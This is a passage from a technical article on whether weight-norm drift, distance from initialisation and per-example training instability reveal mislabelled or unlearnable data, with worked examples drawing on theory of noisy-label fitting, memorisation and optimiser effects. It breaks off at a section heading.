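# Weight-Norm Drift and Per-Example Update Instability as Signs of Mislabelled or Unlearnable Training Data

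## Training signals and the kinds of bad data they are meant to find

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights using examples. Each example usually pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "truck", and the network learns to predict the label from the input. Large datasets contain bad examples because hurried annotators make mistakes, automatic labelling rules fail, and some inputs contain too little information to determine a label. Nobody can check millions of examples by hand, so researchers have looked for signs of bad data by measuring how far the weights move during training and how strongly and erratically each example changes them.

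This work addresses two separate questions. The first is how noisy a dataset is, meaning what share of its labels is wrong, and the second is which examples are bad. A single number recorded for the whole network can help answer the first, but the second requires a number for each example.

### How a network trains

Training starts from random weights. For each example, the network computes a prediction, and a loss function measures the mismatch between the prediction and the label as a single number, the loss. Most image classifiers use cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the labelled class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

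The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Moving every weight a little way against its entry therefore lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, repeats this step with a small random batch of examples at a time:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η × (average of gᵢ over the examples i in the batch)

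Here wₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss (its per-example gradient), and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which takes 500 steps with 50,000 images and batches of 100. A run usually lasts many epochs.

A model with two weights can show how a wrong label affects a training step. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the loss be half the squared error, which Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) analyse in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*. The per-example gradient is then the error (prediction minus label) multiplied by the input. Suppose the weights are (3, 4) and the input is (1, −1), so the prediction is −1. The correct label is 0, but somebody has typed 9. The error is −10 and the gradient is (−10, 10), so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (4, 3). With the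 correct label, the error would have been −1 and the weights would have moved only to (3.1, 3.9), a tenth as far.

But the push would have been just as strong if 9 had been the correct label. A large gradient shows that the model does not yet predict the label, but not why, and this is much of the reason training signals are hard to interpret. The example's gradient, loss and prediction also change from step to step as the weights change. Update instability is how much they fluctuate, either during one run or between runs that start from different random weights.

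### Why bad labels do not show at the end of training

Large networks can fit wrong labels, so mislabelled examples do not necessarily stand out by their high loss after training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. A version of the Inception image network with about 1.65 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On new images it scored 9.78%, no better than guessing, while the same network trained on the true labels with the same settings scored 85.75%. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The networks even fitted images made of random pixels. The training settings did not need to change, and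 training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor.

Networks can fit random labels because they have enough capacity. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can reproduce any labelling of n examples, each described by d numbers. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 103,072 weights, a small fraction of the number in Inception. It is harder to explain why networks with so much capacity still do well on real data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* describes the problem as it stood in 2026. If networks could in effect learn only simple functions, as the classical explanation requires, random labels should leave a high training error, but they do not.

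Final training accuracy is nearly useless for detecting bad data. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only part of the labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the error on new images rose steadily towards that of guessing as corruption increased. Signs of bad labels therefore have to come from the course of training: how far the weights moved to fit them, how large an update each example produced, and when the network fitted each example. Timing can help because networks tend to learn clean patterns before they fit wrong labels.

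### Three measures of weight movement

The weight norm, written ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the weights. Three different quantities describe how the weights have moved from their starting values w₀:

- Weight-norm drift is the change in the norm, ‖wₜ‖ − ‖w₀‖. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, divide it by the starting norm and record it after every epoch, though they use it to forecast whether a training run will succeed and not to judge the data.
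- Distance from initialisation is the norm of the difference, ‖wₜ − w₀‖. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, argue for this quantity over norms measured from zero.
- Path length is the sum of the lengths of all the steps, ‖w₁ − w₀‖ + ‖w₂ − w₁‖ + …, up to the current one.

Weights can move without changing their norm. In the two-weight model, the step from (3, 4) to (4, 3) moves the weights by √2, or about 1.41, but the norm stays at 5 because 9 + 16 and 16 + 9 both equal 25.

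| Route of the weights | Weight-norm drift | Distance from initialisation | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) → (4, 3) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (3, 4) → (4, 4) → (4, 3) | 0 | 1.41 | 2 |
| (3, 4) → (4, 3) → (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 2.83 |
| (3, 4) → (6, 8) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The absolute value of the drift is at most the distance, which is at most the path length. The three are equal only when the weights move straight outwards or straight inwards along the line from zero.

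In large networks, the weight norm can drift much less than the weights move. Suppose that the starting norm is 100 and that training moves the weights by 10 at right angles to the starting weight vector. The new norm is √(100² + 10²), about 100.5, so a movement of 10 appears as a drift of 0.5. The mismatch is worse in wider networks. Nagarajan and Kolter show that, with the usual random starting values, the starting norm of a hidden layer grows roughly as the square root of the number of units in it. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the distance travelled stayed about constant or even fell as the networks grew wider. The norm of a wide network therefore mostly reflects the random starting values.

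Distance and path length are often closer to each other. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove that gradient descent on the whole dataset takes a nearly direct route to a nearby solution if the model's outputs respond neither too weakly nor too strongly to changes in the weights around the starting point. The path length is then at most a fixed multiple of the distance to the nearest perfect fit. Small random batches add back-and-forth movement, which increases path length more than distance.

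### Mislabelled, ambiguous, rare and unlearnable examples

A mislabelled example has a wrong label. *Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) points to two copies of the same image in CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. One copy is labelled "crab" and the other "spider", so at least one label must be wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected new human labels for both datasets, and about 18% of the new CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the new CIFAR-100 labels were wrong.

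An example is ambiguous when competent people disagree on its label. For instance, one careful reader may say that "A man is holding a guitar on a stage" implies "A man is performing", while another may say that he could be tuning up, and neither is mistaken. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such disagreement from error. Annotators explained each label they gave to 500 such sentence pairs, then judged whether the explanations were valid. A label counted as an error if its explanation did not hold up. GPT-4, the best automatic system in their comparison, was worse than people at telling disagreement from error.

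A rare example has a correct label but few similar examples in the data, as an all-white peacock would in a class full of photographs of blue ones. Ravikumar and colleagues plot the losses of easy and hard peacock images from ImageNet during training. The loss on the easy images drops within a few epochs, while the loss on the hard ones stays high for much longer, even though hard images can be correctly labelled.

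An unlearnable example is one that a given model and training procedure can learn to predict only by memorising it. A square of random pixels labelled "truck" and a film review with a rating chosen by coin toss are clear cases. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, mention a less artificial case, images with no discernible features of their class. Whether an example is unlearnable depends on the learner, since a small model may have to memorise the answer to an arithmetic problem that a larger one can work out. The other three kinds of bad data describe possible causes of unlearnability, so the categories overlap. A mislabelled image is usually unlearnable, and a rare one may be so until the dataset includes more of its kind. The phrase "unlearnable examples" also refers to data that its owners have deliberately altered so that networks trained on it perform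 badly, a different subject that *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced and *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) surveys.

George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, make the distinctions more precise. They suppose that each input has a true probability for every possible label, and they count an example as mislabelled if the true probability of its label falls below a chosen threshold. If 99% of inputs of a given kind belong to class A and 1% to class B, an example of that kind labelled B counts as either an error or a legitimate exception, depending on the threshold.

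When many similar examples nearly all have the same label, a different label is probably an error. If they are evenly split between two labels, the inputs are ambiguous and neither label is an error. When there are only a few similar examples and their labels conflict, it is impossible to tell from the data alone whether the odd label is a mistake, an exception or a sign that the input is ambiguous. More data of the same kind would help with the rare examples but would not make the ambiguous ones more predictable.

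### The memorisation score

Since networks fit nearly everything, what distinguishes an example is whether the network could have predicted its label without having trained on it. Feldman and Zhang measure this with the memorisation score, which Feldman had defined in earlier theoretical work. For example i in training set S, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, it is

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S without i]

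where h is the trained network and the probabilities run over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. If networks predict a typical peacock correctly 100% of the time with the photograph in the training set and 98% of the time without it, its score is 0.02. A cat with the label "dog" in otherwise clean data might score close to 1, since networks that never saw it would call it a cat. If all the labels are random and there are ten classes, every example scores about 0.9, because a guess is right one time in ten.

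Computing the score directly means retraining many times without each example. For 50,000 examples and a standard error below 0.1, that takes millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the data. Each example was in the training set of roughly 2,800 networks and absent from that of about 1,200, and the difference between the two groups' accuracy on the example estimates its score. A faster version, which retrained only the last layer of a network that had already seen all the data, failed because it found only 38 examples with scores above 0.25, against 18,099 with full retraining. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) still describes the direct computation as too computationally demanding to be practical, and many training signals are meant to approximate the score from a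 single run.

The 18,099 examples are more than a third of the CIFAR-100 training set, too many to be mostly errors in a dataset that people have cleaned and used for years. Among the images with scores near 1, Feldman and Zhang found atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled ones. A high score therefore means that the model could not reliably predict the label from the rest of the data. The score can also miss errors. If the same image appears twice with the same wrong label, leaving out one copy changes little, because the model still learns the wrong label from the other.

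### Three tests of a signal

The most direct test of a signal is whether it finds label errors. Experimenters usually add the errors themselves so they know which labels are wrong. They then report the AUROC, the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled example above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Even with a high AUROC, people may have to check many correctly labelled examples to find the errors. Suppose 500 labels out of 50,000 are wrong, and a signal with an AUROC of about 0.96 catches 90% of them while also flagging 10% of the correct ones. The flagged set would contain 450 errors and 4,950 correctly labelled examples.

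Studies plant label errors in different ways, so the same stated noise level can mean different things. Ravikumar and colleagues always change a label to a different class. Zhang and colleagues draw the new label at random from all the classes, so with ten classes a tenth of the "corrupted" labels stay correct. Both methods spread errors evenly over the data, whereas real errors tend to gather where inputs are confusing. George and colleagues test detectors on evenly spread errors and on errors from imperfect labelling rules, and they regard the even kind as easier to detect. A good AUROC on planted noise is therefore weaker evidence than the same AUROC on human mistakes.

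Measures of the whole network, such as weight-norm drift, do not rank individual examples, so they are tested on whether they track the share of wrong labels. In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026) trained networks at 21 noise levels from 0% to 100% to test this, then checked a noise detector against the human errors in the relabelled CIFAR-10.

A second test of a training signal is whether it agrees with the memorisation score. Ravikumar and colleagues compared several signals with Feldman and Zhang's published scores. For the 5,000 most memorised CIFAR-100 images, the number of times that a network forgot an example during training had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the score but a correlation of only 0.29. The correlation is more informative, because cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers of similar magnitude, whatever their order. Even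 a signal that agreed perfectly with the memorisation score would not be enough to detect errors, because the score does not separate mislabelled examples from rare ones.

The remaining test is to remove the flagged examples, train again on the rest, and measure accuracy on new data with reliable labels. Training on a subset chosen by a score is called data pruning. George and colleagues include a version of this test alongside AUROC because some examples matter more than others, and a detector that discards a few rare but useful ones may do more harm than one that misses many ordinary mistakes. The test needs a control, since a network trained on less data tends to do worse. Feldman and Zhang therefore compared removing memorised examples with removing the same number at random. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, removing the memorised examples reduced accuracy more.

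## Why wrong labels move the weights further, and what else moves them

A network can give two similar inputs very different outputs only if its weights amplify the small difference between them. Fitting wrong labels often requires this, because a mislabelled truck still looks like the other trucks. This is the main theoretical reason to expect bad data to push the weights far from their starting values. But weights also grow on clean data because of the loss function, the architecture and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), and that growth can be just as large.

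### Two similar inputs with different labels

Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂), and every label is +1 or −1. The margin of an example is its label times the prediction, so it is positive when the prediction has the right sign. Requiring a margin of at least 1 on every example rules out trivially small weights.

Suppose two photographs of trucks have the inputs (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), both with the label +1. The weights (1, 0) predict 1 for both, and no shorter weights reach the margin, so the smallest possible norm is 1. If an annotator labels the second truck −1 by mistake, the requirements become

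w₁ + 0.1w₂ ≥ 1 and −w₁ + 0.1w₂ ≥ 1

Adding them gives 0.2w₂ ≥ 2, so w₂ must be at least 10. The smallest-norm weights that work are (0, 10), with a norm of 10. Moving the inputs to (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05) halves the gap between them and doubles the smallest norm to 20. For any pair of inputs, the norm must be at least the difference between the labels divided by the distance between the inputs, here 2/0.2.

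The norm needed to fit a label therefore depends on the neighbouring inputs. If a third input, (0, 1), which resembles neither truck, is added to the correctly labelled pair, the shortest weights are (1.1, 1) when its label is +1 and (1.1, −1) when its label is −1. Both have a norm of 1.49, so a wrong label on an isolated input needs no larger a norm than the right one. Correct labels can also need a large norm. Two nearly identical photographs of different species, both correctly labelled, need a norm of 10, just as the mislabelled trucks do. If the two inputs are identical and their labels differ, no weights fit both, and some loss always remains.

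Fitting several wrong labels takes a larger weight norm than fitting one. Suppose a cluster contains many pairs of trucks, each pair split by ±0.1 along its own dimension, and most labels are correct. The correct pairs keep w₁ at 1 or more, so fitting one flipped label now takes a weight of 20 along its pair's dimension, and the norm is about 20. Fitting four flipped labels in four different pairs takes a norm of about 40. The norm grows with the square root of the number of wrong labels because the extra weights lie at right angles to each other.

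### The same argument for neural networks

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a version of this rule for networks with one hidden layer. Their network computes f(x) = vᵀφ(Wx). The matrix W holds the trainable weights of k hidden units, and φ is the activation function, a simple nonlinear function of each unit's value. The output weights v stay fixed, half of them at 1/√k and half at −1/√k. The theorem has these assumptions:

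- The first and second derivatives of φ never exceed a bound Γ in size. This excludes ReLU, a very common activation function, because its slope jumps at zero.
- The starting weights W₀ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution.
- The number of hidden units is at least a fixed multiple of d, the number of entries in an input.
- Two inputs of length 1 lie within ε₀ of each other, and their labels differ by at least δ.
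- The weights W fit both labels exactly and lie within a fixed multiple of √k of W₀.

Then, for any t and with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−(k+d)) − 2e^(−t²/2),

‖W − W₀‖ ≥ δ/(CΓε₀) − t/1000

where C is a constant. The norm in this formula is the largest factor by which the matrix W − W₀ can stretch an input. It never exceeds the distance from initialisation, so the bound holds for that distance as well. Apart from the small last term, the result is the linear rule again: the gap between the labels divided by the gap between the inputs.

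At random starting weights, the positive and negative output weights nearly cancel, so nearby inputs get nearby outputs. Moving the weights by a distance D can raise the output's sensitivity to its input by at most a constant multiple of ΓD. For two inputs ε₀ apart to get outputs that differ by δ, the weights must therefore move a distance of at least the order of δ/(Γε₀).

The theorem is about where the fitting weights lie, so it holds for any loss function and any optimiser. It does not assume that either label is wrong, so it also applies to two nearby inputs with different correct labels. Because the constant C has no stated value, the theorem shows how the distance scales but not how large it is for a particular network.

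Li and colleagues also proved that a network can learn the true labels while its weights stay close to their initial values. They assume that the inputs fall into K tight clusters of roughly equal size, that all true labels within a cluster agree, and that at most a fraction δ/8 of the labels in each cluster are wrong. Here δ is the smallest gap between the numbers that stand for different classes, so with classes numbered 0 and 1, at most one label in eight can be wrong. The width the network needs depends on the number of clusters but not on the number of examples, and training uses gradient descent on the squared error. After a number of steps that depends only on the clusters, the network predicts the true label of every training input, including the mislabelled ones. The distance of its weights from initialisation is then of the order of √K, regardless of the number of wrong labels.

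The weights must move much further to fit the wrong labels. With n examples and a share ρ of wrong labels, Li and colleagues estimate a distance of at least about √(ρn/K) × δ/ε₀, so four times as many wrong labels double this minimum. The estimate assumes that each cluster has no more wrong labels than an input has entries.

Opposite labels require more movement because changing the weights can shift both predictions together more easily than it can separate them. In the two-truck model, a movement of length 1 can raise both predictions by 1, but it can move them in opposite directions by only 0.1 each. Fitting equal labels therefore requires a movement of 1, and fitting opposite labels requires a movement of 10. Li and colleagues generalise this by splitting the initial errors into a part that similar examples share and a part on which they conflict. If a movement of length 1 changes the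 conflicting part by at most ε, the weights must move a distance of at least E/ε to remove a conflicting error of size E.

Real images seem to have the same structure. Li and colleagues measured how the outputs of a network with about 270,000 weights respond to small weight changes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. For the same amount of weight movement, only 10 to 20 independent patterns of change in the predictions were at least a tenth as large as the largest one. A network can therefore shift its predictions in a few broad ways with little weight movement, but nearly every other change, including most patterns of random label errors, requires much more. In an experiment with 3,000 MNIST digits, the weights also ended up further from initialisation when more labels were corrupted.

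The theory supports distance from initialisation better than it supports weight-norm drift. One lemma by Li and colleagues puts a lower bound on the weight norm itself, but the starting norm of a wide network usually exceeds it. A network with 1,000 hidden units and 20-dimensional inputs, the size in one of their simulations, starts with a norm of about √20,000, or 141. With 20 wrong labels in a cluster, a label gap of 1, ε₀ = 0.5 and Γ = 1, the lemma requires a norm of only 1.8. The network can fit all these labels without its norm growing.

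All of this assumes that a wrong label stays the same throughout training. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studied a model that predicts v₁²x₁ + v₂²x₂ + …, with far more weights than examples, and added a new random error to the label at every step. The error multiplies each weight by a factor slightly above or below 1, which shrinks the weight on balance because multiplying by 1.1 and then by 0.9 leaves 0.99 of it. With a suitable learning-rate schedule, training recovered the true solution, in which most weights are zero, even from very large starting weights. Gradient descent without the noise ended at solutions with large norms. So noisy labels can lower the weight norm when the model has no fixed error to memorise, as might happen if a dataset supplied a different annotator's label in each epoch.

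### The cost of memorising grows with the dataset

In grokking, a network first reaches perfect accuracy on its training data while failing on new data, and much later learns to predict new data correctly too. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this by comparing how much weight norm two kinds of solution need to produce a given logit, the raw score for a class before the network converts scores into probabilities.

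Suppose researchers train a network on D examples, then add one more. If the network already predicts the new label, its weights do not need to change. Otherwise, their norm must grow to fit the new example. A solution that generalises therefore needs the same weight norm however large the dataset becomes, while one that memorises needs a larger norm with nearly every added example.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained some on completely random labels, so that these networks could only memorise. To get networks that only generalised, they trained others on large datasets with true labels and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from a known algorithm for the task. They repeated this over many runs, varying the dataset size, the random seed and the strength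 of weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to produce the same logit, but the generalising networks did not.

Every label in the memorising runs was random, so the experiment did not measure the effect of a few wrong labels in otherwise clean data. The argument still applies to that case, because the rest of the data does not help a network predict a wrong label. It also applies to a correct label on a rare example. Memorising therefore adds norm whatever the reason for it, so extra norm, like a high memorisation score, does not separate errors from exceptions.

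The extra norm that memorising requires is also hard to estimate from a single run. Varma and colleagues found large differences between random seeds, and some memorising networks needed less norm than generalising ones. They expect memorising to require less norm on very small datasets, so a small clean dataset may look like a noisy one. Their explanation also relies on weight decay, which favours solutions with small norms. Without weight decay or something similar, the final norm may be much larger than the data require.

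### How one step changes the norm

What a run records depends on the steps it took as well as on the solution it reached. One step of plain gradient descent moves the weights w to w − ηg, and multiplying out the square gives the change in the norm exactly:

‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² − 2η⟨w, g⟩ + η²‖g‖²

The inner product ⟨w, g⟩ is w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … over all the weights. It is the rate at which the loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion. If larger weights would lower the loss, the inner product is negative and its term lengthens the weights. If they would raise the loss, its term shortens the weights. The squared-gradient term η²‖g‖² is never negative. It appears because even a step at right angles to the weights leaves them a little longer.

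The earlier example, with weights (3, 4), input (1, −1) and learning rate 0.1, illustrates both terms. The squared norm starts at 25.

| Label | Gradient | −2η⟨w, g⟩ | η²‖g‖² | New weights | New norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | (−1, 1) | −0.2 | 0.02 | (3.1, 3.9) | 4.98 |
| 9 (wrong) | (−10, 10) | −2 | 2 | (4, 3) | 5 |
| −11 (wrong) | (10, −10) | 2 | 2 | (2, 5) | 5.39 |

Both wrong labels move the weights equally far, but one leaves the norm unchanged and the other increases it, because the change in norm depends on the direction of an example's update as well as its size.

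In classification, whether an example lengthens or shortens the weights depends on whether the model predicts its label. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)) for an example with margin m, the inner product of the gradient and the weights is −m times the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label. This is about −0.24 at a margin of 2, which lengthens the weights, and about 1.76 at a margin of −2, which shortens them. A mislabelled example can therefore reduce the norm through this term while the classifier still predicts the true class, and increase it only after the classifier has begun to fit the wrong label. The same signs hold for deep ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to each unit), because scaling up all the weights scales up the outputs. The gradient-weight alignment of an example is its inner product divided by the lengths of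 the two vectors.

Averaging over a batch obscures these individual effects. The inner-product term is an average over the examples, but the squared-gradient term uses the length of the average gradient, in which opposing gradients cancel. If one example in a batch of 100 has a gradient of length 10 and the others have zero gradient, the squared-gradient term adds 0.01η² to the squared weight norm. If that example were alone in its batch, the term would add 100η². Smaller batches cancel less of the random variation between examples, so they can produce more growth from the same data.

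### Clean data that the network can classify perfectly

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives the most direct counterexample to the idea that weight growth reveals bad labels. It studies a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss or a similar one, such as cross-entropy, on data that some choice of weights classifies perfectly. Once every prediction has the right sign, doubling the weights makes each prediction more confident and lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero but no finite weights reach it, so the norm grows without limit.

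Soudry and colleagues also found the rate. After t steps with a small enough fixed learning rate, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. In the two-truck model, ŵ has norm 1 with correct labels and norm 10 with one flipped label. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps therefore ends up adding about 2.3 to the norm with clean labels and about 23 with the wrong one. Wrong labels change the speed of growth, but there is growth in both cases.

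The order can reverse early in training. The table shows the norm when the two-truck model starts from zero and gradient descent minimises the average logistic loss with a learning rate of 0.2.

| Steps | Both labels correct | One label flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 29.0 |

With correct labels, both examples push w₁ upwards and the weights grow quickly at first. With one label flipped, the two pushes on w₁ cancel, and only the weak push on w₂ remains. But the noisy weights overtake the clean ones after about 500 steps. A single norm reading therefore means little without a comparable run, and which run has the larger norm depends on the training step.

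Training usually continues well past perfect training accuracy. In the linear setting, the loss falls roughly as 1/t while the norm keeps rising with log t, so a clean run that lasts longer can end with a larger norm than a noisy run that stopped early. Squared error does not have this particular effect, because finite weights can reach its minimum.

### Layers whose output ignores the scale of the weights

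Many networks contain normalisation layers, such as batch normalisation, which subtracts a unit's batch mean from each of its values and divides by the batch standard deviation. If all the weights leading into the unit double, its values, their mean and their standard deviation all double, so the normalised values stay the same. Researchers call such weights scale-invariant.

Scaling these weights up does not change the loss, so the inner product ⟨w, g⟩ of the weights and the gradient is zero. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, note that each step of plain gradient descent therefore adds η²‖g‖² to the squared norm. The norm of a scale-invariant layer can only rise, whether the labels are clean or wrong, unless the optimiser contains something that shrinks it.

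Suppose a layer starts with a norm of 10, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient norm stays at 1. Each step adds 0.01 to the squared norm, so after 10,000 steps it has risen from 100 to 200 and the norm is about 14.1. If mislabelled data kept the gradient norm at 3, each step would add 0.09 and the final norm would be about 31.6. Clean data with a gradient norm of 1 would also reach 31.6 if the learning rate were 0.3, so a larger norm can be a sign of bad data but isn't enough to identify it.

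Holding the gradient constant also exaggerates the gap. For scale-invariant weights, the gradient is inversely proportional to the weight norm, as both Arora and colleagues and *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) derive. If the gradient norm starts at 1 or 3 and then shrinks only for this reason, the fourth power of the weight norm grows at a steady rate, and the final weight norms are closer together than they would be with a constant gradient.

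| Learning rate | Gradient norm at the start | Final norm, constant gradient | Final norm, shrinking gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 31.6 | 20.9 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 31.6 | 20.9 |

The norm of a scale-invariant layer does not affect its predictions, but it affects how fast the layer learns, because a step of a given length turns a longer weight vector through a smaller angle. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how far this holds in language models, whose weights are only approximately scale-invariant. They trained the same model several times on the same text with very different schedules for the learning rate and the weight norm, chosen so that the ratio of the two matched at every step. The median difference between the loss curves was 0.0025 over 26 such comparisons, whereas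 changing only the random seed in one of these set-ups shifted the loss by 0.011 to 0.016.

Runs can therefore learn the same things from the same data at nearly the same pace while their weight norms follow quite different curves. How closely the runs agreed depended on the architecture. In one model, removing a normalisation step inside the attention layers and holding the remaining normalisation gains fixed raised the average difference from 0.0023 to 0.018.

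### Weight decay and adaptive optimisers

Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. This shrinkage is proportional to the norm, so it increases as the weights grow until it balances the growth from the gradients. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculated the norm at which the two effects cancel, assuming that random variation between batches dominates the gradient, and found that their predictions also matched real networks well.

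For plain stochastic gradient descent on scale-invariant weights, a short calculation gives the balance. Each step adds η²G²/‖w‖² to the squared norm, where G is the gradient's length when the weights have norm 1, and weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². The two are equal when

‖w‖ = (ηG²/2λ)^(1/4)

A threefold increase in G thus raises the norm by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Wrong labels can make gradients larger, so the norm still carries some information about the data, but a ninefold increase in the learning rate or a ninefold cut in weight decay raises it by the same factor. A layer that starts above its balance point shrinks, whether or not the labels are correct.

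The widely used optimiser Adam removes even this trace. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so its steps are about the same length whether gradients are large or small. For a vector of C weights trained with AdamW, the version of Adam with separate weight decay, Kosson and colleagues find an equilibrium norm of √(ηC/2λ), which does not depend on the gradient. With 1,000 weights, a learning rate η of 0.001 and a decay λ of 0.1, the norm settles near 2.2, even if wrong labels triple every gradient.

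The weight norm can drift for a long time before it reaches equilibrium. The influence of the starting weights fades over roughly 1/(2ηλ) steps, which is 5,000 steps in the example above but 50,000 if the decay is 0.01. In a shorter run, the drift mostly reflects the approach to equilibrium, which depends on the starting norm and the settings.

### Norm growth in transformers

In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) found that the weight norm of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million weights, grew almost exactly in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. They measured it at 104 checkpoints, and it grew faster in the later layers. The norms also grew in smaller transformers that they trained on Wikipedia text and on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

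They compared two explanations for the growth in weight norm. If the steps pointed in the same direction as the weights, the norm would have grown much faster than it did. If the steps were perpendicular to the weights, the squared norm would be a running sum of squared step lengths, so with steps of roughly constant length the norm would grow as the square root of the number of steps. The measurements fit the second explanation better, since the cosine of the angle between the steps and the weights rose to only about 0.15 early in training and then fell towards zero. Many small, nearly perpendicular steps therefore explain the growth without any bad data.

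Merrill and colleagues trained transformers for one epoch with AdamW across a range of settings and found that the weight norm usually still grew at a weight decay of 0.01, a common default, though strong decay could prevent this. One epoch is short compared with the time such weak decay takes to act, so these results do not conflict with the equilibrium formula.

With newer optimisers, the weight norm depends even more on design choices. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), training of the most advanced models is shifting from AdamW to Muon, which turns each layer's update into a matrix of standard size before applying it. Those updates are not perpendicular to the weights, so the older equilibrium argument does not apply to Muon as it stands. In *Muown*, Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) found that under Muon without weight decay, the largest factor by which a weight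 matrix can stretch its input drifts upwards during training, which they attribute to the matrix's rows growing longer.

*MuonGS* (2026) compares four variants of Muon by training language models of 160 and 400 million weights on the same web text for 20,000 steps. The weight norm grew the most without weight decay. With weight decay, it rose and then fell. The MuonGS variant produced slow, moderate growth, and MuonH kept the norm constant. Because the data were the same each time, the differences between the norm curves came from the optimiser.

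MuonH rescales each weight matrix to its starting norm after every step, using a method from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). In their tests on models of up to 1.2 billion weights, an AdamW baseline needed roughly 20 to 30% more training text to reach the same loss. The method leaves a few parts free, including the word embeddings (the vectors that represent words or pieces of words) and the normalisation gains. It does constrain the attention and feed-forward matrices, so their norms don't drift whatever the data contain, and only changes in the direction of their weights can be measured.

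## Whether the weight norm shows how noisy a dataset is

Many things besides wrong labels move the weights. If an experimenter changes only the labels and keeps the network, optimiser and learning rate fixed, distance from initialisation grows with the share of wrong labels. The weight norm is a much poorer guide to label noise, and in some experiments the two are almost unrelated.

### Distance from initialisation

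Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with four hidden layers on MNIST after giving random labels to a varying share of the images. The larger the share, the further the weights ended up from their starting values, and the effect was stronger with more training images. The same trend appeared when they used only two classes of digits and squared error. These results agree with the theory of Li and colleagues, in which the weights must move further to fit more wrong labels.

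The stopping rule probably helped the weight norm reflect label noise. In the main experiment, training continued until the network's raw score for the labelled class beat every other class's score by at least 10 on 99% of the images, which corresponds to a probability above 0.999. A run with many random labels could therefore take as many steps as it needed to fit them. With a fixed number of steps, the order of the norms can reverse, as it did early on in the two-truck model.

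Distance also depends on the size of the dataset. Nagarajan and Kolter found that, with correct labels, it usually grew in proportion to the number of training examples raised to a power between 0.25 and 0.4, so sixteen times as many clean images would roughly double or triple it. A doubled distance could therefore come from worse labels or from more data, and telling which requires a comparable run on clean data of the same size.

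### One layer's eigenvalues predict what the norm does not

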